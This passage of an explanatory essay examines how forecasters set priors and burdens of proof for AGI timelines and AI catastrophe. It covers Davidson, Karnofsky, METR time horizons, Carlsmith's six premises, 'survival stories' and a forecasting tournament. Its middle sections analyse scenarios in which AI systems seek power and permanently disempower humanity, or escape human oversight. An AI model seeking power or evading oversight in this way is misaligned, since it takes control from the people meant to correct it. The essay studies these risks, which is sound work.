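Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- **The first-trial probability** is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at one half.
- **The starting date** determines how many failures to count.
- **The definition of a trial** can be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or a given increase in computing power.
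- **The number of "virtual successes"** controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one, and Davidson preferred a value between one half and one.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1 / (N + n). Multiplying out the years as before gives:

**chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)**

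Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4 percent, for AGI by 2036.

To choose that number, Davidson needed reference classes, and he used four.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
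| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | The method shouldn't forecast a flood of such inventions | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How often people resolve an open one | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. Well-documented classes tend to be less relevant, and even a well-documented rate can change. AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics, so the historical rate for conjectures may already be out of date.

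Davidson chose a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly, so a large share of all the effort ever made would fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate rose from 4 percent to 8 percent when he counted researcher-years and to 15 percent when he counted computing power. He then combined the three approaches, assigned a 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He set the weights by intuition and said others would get different results.

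A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and called the whole approach useless. Davidson's report partly answers this objection, because the method doesn't need trials. One can instead treat the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and the result depends much more on the inputs than on the picture of repeated attempts. This addresses the mathematical problem, but the inputs still rest heavily on judgment.

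Under this method, decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence for a very low probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have already believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

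The method also leaves out almost everything people have learned about AI. AI still doesn't meet Davidson's definition of AGI, so his calendar-year formula now has 70 failures and ten years left to 2036. The central estimate falls from 4.2 percent to 2.6 percent, partly because less time remains. Yet over the same period, AI agents became able to finish day-long software tasks. Davidson said that his framework excluded evidence about how close AGI was and that he meant it as a prior for people to update, so anyone who quotes it today as a forecast has left out that update.

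### Karnofsky and the reaction that a claim is too wild

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, when he wrote *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. In it, he asked how good a forecast has to be before anyone should take it seriously. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, in particular systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of it at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

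He expected many readers to find this too wild to believe without extremely good arguments, as he had at first. He explained that people who react this way usually have a reference class in mind. A founder who says their company will be the next Google may have a plan with no obvious flaw, but hardly any of the many startups become Google. The reaction amounts to a low prior, and a person can then ask what evidence would overcome it.

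Bayes' rule can turn each prior Karnofsky discussed into a burden of proof. The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio that evidence would need to raise the prior to Karnofsky's own probability. The first three priors are Davidson's central estimates.

| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
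| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About 67% | About 8 |
| This is the most important century, out of 1,000 | 0.1% | 15–30% | About 180 to 430 |
| This is the most important century, out of 10 million | 0.00001% | 15–30% | About 2 to 4 million |

The last two rows come from a skeptical argument that Karnofsky said was close to his biggest source of hesitation. The argument is that most centuries can't be the most important one. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are at least 1,000 centuries to choose from, and if civilization lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions.

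Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and programmable computers are less than a century old. If civilization lasts for billions of years, people alive today are also among the first, and so are unusually well placed to affect its future. He thought this raised the prior to about 1 in 1,000, which he admitted was still about 100 times too low for his claim. His reply follows Reichenbach's advice by narrowing the class from all centuries to centuries like this one, but we know of only one such century and so have no statistics for the narrower class.

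A second objection was that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for 200 years, while the AI Karnofsky described might push growth to 100 percent a year. He answered that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one projection from that longer history has it becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065. The choice of starting date matters here, as it did with Laplace's rule. Karnofsky conceded that the objection made him especially skeptical of transformative AI by 2036.

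He was less persuaded by the complaint that people have always said AI was coming soon. A review of past forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The second wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow commercial systems. On this reading, the class "overconfident predictions of human-level AI" contains one large failure rather than an unbroken series.

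Five years later, Karnofsky's figure for 2036 looks cautious. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 is a very light burden of proof. A skeptic need only think that the progress since 2021 was slightly more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Explosive economic growth has not begun, so the second objection still has some force. The claim about the most important century has gained much less support, since it also depends on what happens after transformative AI arrives.

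### Reference class tennis

Some of the best-known arguments about reference classes for AI took place on LessWrong and concerned the "singularity". Here the word means an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself, gets better at doing so and quickly surpasses human ability by a wide margin. A user called taw assigned belief in the singularity to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said that such beliefs had a success rate of 0 percent.

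The economist Robin Hanson had used a different reference class, past jumps in the growth rate. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farming populations doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extended the series and expected the next kind of economy to double every week or two.

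Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early voice warning about the dangers of AI, called this exchange "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. To show how easy it is to propose a reference class, he offered one of his own. Self-improving AI could be grouped with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, which would imply that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. He complained that someone can always say afterwards which class an event belonged to, but that this doesn't help anyone choose the class beforehand.

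The other two classes also have problems. A record of no successes doesn't justify a probability of zero. By Laplace's rule, 100 failed prophecies would leave about a 1 percent chance for the next one. The record also depends on who counts as a prophet. If someone in 1780 had predicted that steam engines would change how nearly everybody lived, we would probably call that engineering rather than prophecy. Hanson's class has only four members, so adding one could change the forecast a lot. A commenter on *The weak inside view*, Yudkowsky's earlier post criticizing Hanson's forecast, pointed out that one could add others, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

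Yudkowsky accepted that base rates work well in some settings. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. He compared this to drawing balls from the same barrel, because there are many past cases, they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them. He didn't think the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI were alike in this way, so he preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions.

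Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He saw the difference between outside and inside views as one of degree. Outside views rely on surface features whose usefulness is widely known, while inside views rely on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to see how well the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for other people who used them to forecast. Neither man persuaded the other, but Hanson's reply is a good one, because a forecaster who refuses to pick a reference class still needs some reason to trust the theory that replaces it.

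The phrase "the outside view" adds to the problem by suggesting that there is only one. *Model combination and adjustment*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, recommended saying "an outside view" and using several reference classes at once. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term. He argued that they were by then applying it to base rates, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and even distrust of anything that sounded weird. Research on forecasting supports the use of base rates, but it is not evidence for distrusting whatever sounds weird. If people name the specific method they are using, others can ask how well it has worked.

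### Thorstad's case for a heavy burden

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion carry a heavy burden of proof, and he does so without comparing them to failed prophets. He questions the assumption, which an explosion requires, that AI's ability will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human ability. He considers this an extraordinary claim and finds that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't given it enough support.

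His reasons come largely from how research and growth usually go. Good ideas become harder to find, so keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The slowest step in a process can hold it back even when most of the others speed up. Physical resources run out. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

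These are good reasons for a low prior, but diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it will take less time, even though ideas have become harder to find. If it requires more than twice as much, it will take longer. Someone who predicts an explosion therefore has to show that the multiple will stay below two for many doublings in a row, which is hard to do.

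METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lacked decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration and stresses that METR observed no strong diminishing returns.

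This evidence makes an explosion more likely than it looked when Thorstad wrote, but it covers about a year at one company. Outsiders also can't judge it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR can update on its conclusion, but they can't work out an independent likelihood ratio.

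### No change or a continued trend

Disagreements about AI progress over the next year or so are more about which of two defaults to start from than about bold predictions. One default is that AI will stay about as capable as it is now until someone shows otherwise. The other is that it will keep improving at its recent rate.

The usual measure is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success, so it measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works.

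Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The two defaults, no change and a continued trend, therefore differ by a factor of about ten after one year. An older estimate of the trend falls between them.

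| Default | Time horizon in November 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 27 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's earlier estimate | About 90 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | About 270 hours |

For a person working 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work.

Extrapolating the trend has predicted better so far than assuming no change. In March 2025 the time horizon was about one hour. Assuming no change, the forecast for November 2026 would have been one hour, and assuming a doubling every seven months, it would have been about seven. Both were too low, the first by a factor of 27 and the second by a factor of about four. These factors are approximate because the tasks changed in between, but that change would have to be enormous to account for the no-change forecast's error.

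Extrapolating the trend has also been more accurate than at least one bolder prediction. Some arguments in early 2025 suggested a sudden jump that year, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that no such jump happened. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and the seven-month trend would have given a bit more than an hour and a half. He did find that progress was speeding up, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

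A forecaster who decides to follow the trend must therefore still choose which years to include. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the revision was a mistake.

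No one can be sure that the trend will last, either. METR prefers an exponential curve to one that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gave a reason to expect a slowdown that year or the next. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share can't keep rising forever. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same rate, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by November.

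### How far the trend reaches

The measuring method could also account for part of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. But this can't explain the recent pace, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025 and the doubling time has shortened since.

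*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a second reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the new tasks, the trend still gives roughly 220 to 350 hours from a starting point of 27 hours, but that starting point could be far from the true value.

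The larger doubt is about what the tasks represent. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The November update included tasks that call for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

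Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam estimated the extrapolated figures from a general index of benchmark scores, which critics of the essay called a poor stand-in. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to apply METR's trend to office work in general.

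Anyone who expects progress to stop on software tasks with checkable answers has the burden of explaining why, but anyone who extends METR's trend to research judgment or ordinary office work has to show that it applies there.

### What could justify choosing one class

Yudkowsky's comparison with a barrel gives a usable test. METR's trend passes it fairly well for the coming year, because the trend draws on many models that a few companies built by similar methods, and the same companies will probably build the next ones. It does less well over ten years, when the methods may have changed. A class of four jumps in growth spread over hundreds of millions of years fails the test.

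A reference class is also easier to justify when a mechanism explains why its pattern should hold in the new case. Investors have good reason to doubt that a rising share price will keep rising, because if the rise were predictable, buyers would already have pushed the price up. No comparable process cancels out predictable progress in AI, so the friends adgeo described were applying a stock-market rule where the mechanism behind it is missing.

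People who expect a break with the past also have to give a reason. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that old base rates stop applying once AI changes the conditions that produced them. That may be true, but Hanson had already warned that people usually defend their inside view by calling the present case exceptional, as many did during the dotcom boom. The claim is more convincing when its proponent can name the condition that changed and show that the old rate depended on it. Davidson did this with the Bronze Age. The pace of technological progress has changed enormously since then, and a forecast that counts each year as an equal attempt depends on that pace.

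Often no class is clearly best, and then it is sensible to use several and weight them. This makes very low estimates harder to justify. Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4.2 percent, while counting 10,000 years of civilization gives 0.16 percent. Someone who gives the two equal weight today gets 2.2 percent, which is about half the higher figure but more than 13 times the lower one. To get below 0.5 percent, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure that the 10,000-year class was the right one. A person who starts from a tiny probability therefore has the burden of showing that they can be that confident in their choice of class.

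## Arguments with many steps: is safety or catastrophe the default?

A forecaster who can't find a convincing reference class can break the question into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Whoever chooses the steps can put the burden of proof on one side without saying so, even though the method looks neutral.

Suppose someone thinks that a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and gives each a 50 percent chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1.6 percent. Someone else thinks that survival requires three things to happen, and also gives each a 50 percent chance. That makes the probability of survival 12.5 percent and the probability of catastrophe 87.5 percent. Both people gave every step even odds, but the second thinks catastrophe is 56 times as likely as the first does.

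A participant in a 2023 forecasting study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, named these two ways of thinking. *Default-success* reasoning assumes that many things must happen for catastrophe to occur, while *default-failure* reasoning assumes that many things must happen for us to survive. Commercial flying is a default-success activity, since a crash usually takes several failures at once, such as bad weather, a misheard instruction and a skipped checklist. Writing a new program is a default-failure activity, since the program rarely works the first time and a programmer who fixes one bug usually finds another.

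People in the study reasoned both ways about AI. A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Kim wrote that there were many ways humanity could develop artificial general intelligence and survive. Teshi, a worried participant, put the chance of extinction at around 60 percent without relying on any particular chain of events, because Teshi expected people to lose control after building something much more capable than themselves.

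### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known multi-step estimate has the default-success form, although its author is worried about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy.

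His argument has six premises, and he estimated each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do the same. They worked alone at first and then discussed the questions as a team. The table shows the medians of their final forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
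| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
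| **All six, by multiplication** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Here, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically have, so it doesn't have to involve extinction.

Multiplying the probabilities of only the first four premises gives about 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters, so they nearly agreed on the chance that AI systems would seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Almost all of their disagreement was about whether people would regain control after that, and whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. The second question is partly moral, so a good forecasting record is less of a reason to defer to someone's answer.

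The exercise moved Carlsmith a little towards the superforecasters, but he said most of their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions. His own numbers were not very stable either. The result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

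The premises about feasibility and incentives look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Someone who treats both as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets about 10 percent.

Other reviewers had given overall estimates ranging from 0.00002 percent, from David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Thorstad gave a probability of 0.1 percent to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build. Soares objected to the argument's structure as well as its numbers. He thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, and that Carlsmith had therefore set the argument up the wrong way round.

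### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne openly try to put the burden of proof on the skeptics. They start from an argument with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so anyone who expects survival should be able to say which one and why. Each answer is a "survival story", and they consider four.

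| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI | Abilities keep improving, and AI may speed up its own development |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country and company gains by carrying on while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control |
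| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over a very long time |

To calculate the probability that humanity is destroyed, they estimate how likely each story is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four estimates. They compare this to tossing up to four differently weighted coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. By "destroyed" they mean that within a few thousand years AI causes human extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

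They worked out the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns show how likely each person thinks a story is to succeed if the stories to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
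| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also imagined a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. That person's estimate should run from 32 to 81 percent. The paper has 24 percent as the lower end, which would be correct for five stories.

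Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent and that anyone who gives a lower estimate needs a lot of confidence. For example, suppose the two plateau stories together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. That leaves at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping the overall risk below 5 percent requires more than a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works.

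This is correct, but the confidence required is less extreme than it sounds. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, a 53 percent chance for each lowers the risk to 5 percent, a 68 percent chance lowers it to 1 percent, and an 82 percent chance lowers it to 0.1 percent. A skeptic could find every story doubtful and still reach a fairly low number, because only one has to succeed.

### What happens to the futures nobody listed

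Both arguments multiply probabilities in the same way, despite the talk of reversing the burden. In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, and in Cappelen and colleagues' argument, it requires four stories to fail. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe: nobody can build the systems (35 percent), or failing that, nobody has a strong incentive to (20 percent), and so on. He necessarily got the same answer, because each percentage is the original one subtracted from 100.

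The two arguments differ in how they treat futures that nobody has listed. Carlsmith's calculation counts every future that departs from his six premises as safe, while the survival-story calculation counts every future that fits none of the four stories as doom. Each calculation assumes its default without giving evidence for it.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, concluded that people should use both kinds of argument, since one like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound on the risk and survival stories give an upper bound. Carlsmith had already accepted that his argument gives a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit his premises.

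Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where those that share human goals might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they were happy to add it as a fifth story. If the moderate optimist gives this story a 50 percent chance, the risk halves to about 3 percent, while a 10 percent chance lowers the risk only to 5.6 percent.

They also agreed that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound was much too high. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason you hadn't thought of. But we can make that list because we have seen many people miss parties. We have no such experience with highly capable AI, so it is much harder to know what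 the list of survival stories leaves out.

The bounds are also only as reliable as the numbers people put in. Carlsmith's 5 percent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent can't be treated as a narrow range for the risk, because Carlsmith's figure covers only power-seeking AI and stops at 2070, while the optimist's covers thousands of years and includes terrorists who misuse AI. To bracket the risk, someone would have to apply both methods to the same outcome with the same deadline.

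### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each, or about 2 percent overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

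Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He described three mistakes. People forget to estimate each stage's probability assuming the earlier stages have happened, or they try to but don't adjust their estimates enough. They leave out other routes to the same result. And they avoid assigning probabilities close to 1, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence.

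That reluctance alone can make the final estimate much too low. If six steps each have a true probability of 95 percent, all six will happen 74 percent of the time. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent for a single step will estimate 26 percent at most.

Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He had deliberately considered only one route because he thought it was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

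Kaufman had a point, because one surprising election is not much of a track record. Carlsmith adds that an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things have to happen. But another commenter gave a good reason to think that even a careful forecaster will struggle with many steps. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason that also made the later steps more likely, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded. Kaufman had about 30 steps, and it would be very hard to adjust each probability for everything that the success of the earlier steps implied.

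The estimates for Carlsmith's argument fit Yudkowsky's complaint but don't prove it. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 percent is five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Part of the superforecasters' gap could come from multiplying medians, since the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next. The gaps also don't show whether the direct estimates or the products are more accurate.

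Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by cutting his six premises to three, and got 4.6 percent. He doubted this helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make a risk look too large. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each 5 percent because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is about 40 percent. If the right figure for each is 1 percent, the chance is just under 10 percent. People who say that there are "so many ways it could go wrong" should therefore be careful with small probabilities, just as skeptics should be with large ones.

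### Six steps with a common cause

The example of six steps at 50 percent shows how much correlation matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step towards catastrophe has an 80 percent chance if AI is hard to control and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Taken separately, each step still has a 50 percent chance.

The probability that all six happen is no longer 1.6 percent, however. It is the average of the two cases:

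**½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = about 13 percent**

That is more than eight times higher. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next one more likely. The correct probabilities for the six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, are roughly 50, 68, 76, 79, 80 and 80 percent. A forecaster who assigns 50 percent to all six is assuming that the earlier steps provide no evidence about the later ones.

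Now take the person who thought that survival needed three things to happen. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance if AI is easy to control and a 20 percent chance if it is hard. The probability of survival rises from 12.5 percent to 26 percent, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 87.5 percent to 74 percent. Allowing for the common cause moves both people towards the middle and cuts the gap between them from 86 percentage points to 61. The rest of the gap remains because they still disagree about what has to happen.

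Survival stories have the same weakness. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favor any outcome should put the risk higher than the simple calculation does, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that an AI system in conflict with humanity would also be harder to oversee. If the moderate optimist thinks oversight would have only a 20 percent chance of working once alignment had failed, the risk rises from 6.25 percent to 10 percent.

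### What a fair decomposition requires

Before estimating a step, a forecaster should picture a world in which all the earlier steps have happened and ask what would explain it. They should be willing to give extreme probabilities, such as 97 percent or 2 percent, when they believe them. It also helps to estimate the conclusion directly, then redo the argument with fewer steps and again from the opposite side. If the answers differ a lot, at least one of them is wrong, and the forecaster has to find out why before quoting any of them.

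The choice to assume success or failure by default needs its own evidence. Someone who treats advanced AI like commercial flying should be able to point to a comparable safety record, or explain why AI doesn't need one. If they compare it to untested software instead, they have to explain why people couldn't find and fix the faults in time, as programmers usually do.

Finally, the estimate has to include catastrophes in futures where at least one step fails. Carlsmith's six premises leave about 95 percent of the probability to such futures. He would add one or two percentage points for them, which implies that at most about 2 percent of them end in the kind of catastrophe he was estimating. If the right share were 5 percent, his total would nearly double, to about 10 percent, without any change to the six premises.

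## A forecasting tournament that rewarded persuasion

Forecasters rely on their own judgment for most of the numbers, whether they start from a reference class or a chain of steps. One way to improve that judgment is to pay people for accuracy and have them defend their reasoning to others who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

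The tournament brought together superforecasters, who had good records of predicting events such as election results, and experts, who had studied the dangers. Each group had some reason to think the other should have to prove its case.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, the answers arrive slowly, and few short-term events are good predictors of long-term ones. The organizers' recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three to four months. Participants were offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy.

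The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the organizers, gives these two figures the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest worked on other risks.

### Stages and rewards

Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

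The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as the cost of training AI. Participants also wrote out their reasons. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes whether or not their arguments were right.

For questions with answers by 2030, the organizers set money aside for accuracy bonuses and used a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One common rule penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20 percent, 0.20 for reporting zero and 0.25 for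 reporting 50 percent.

That doesn't work for extinction by 2100. Hardly anyone would change a forecast for a small bonus in 2100, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect it. For the long-run questions, the organizers used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were.

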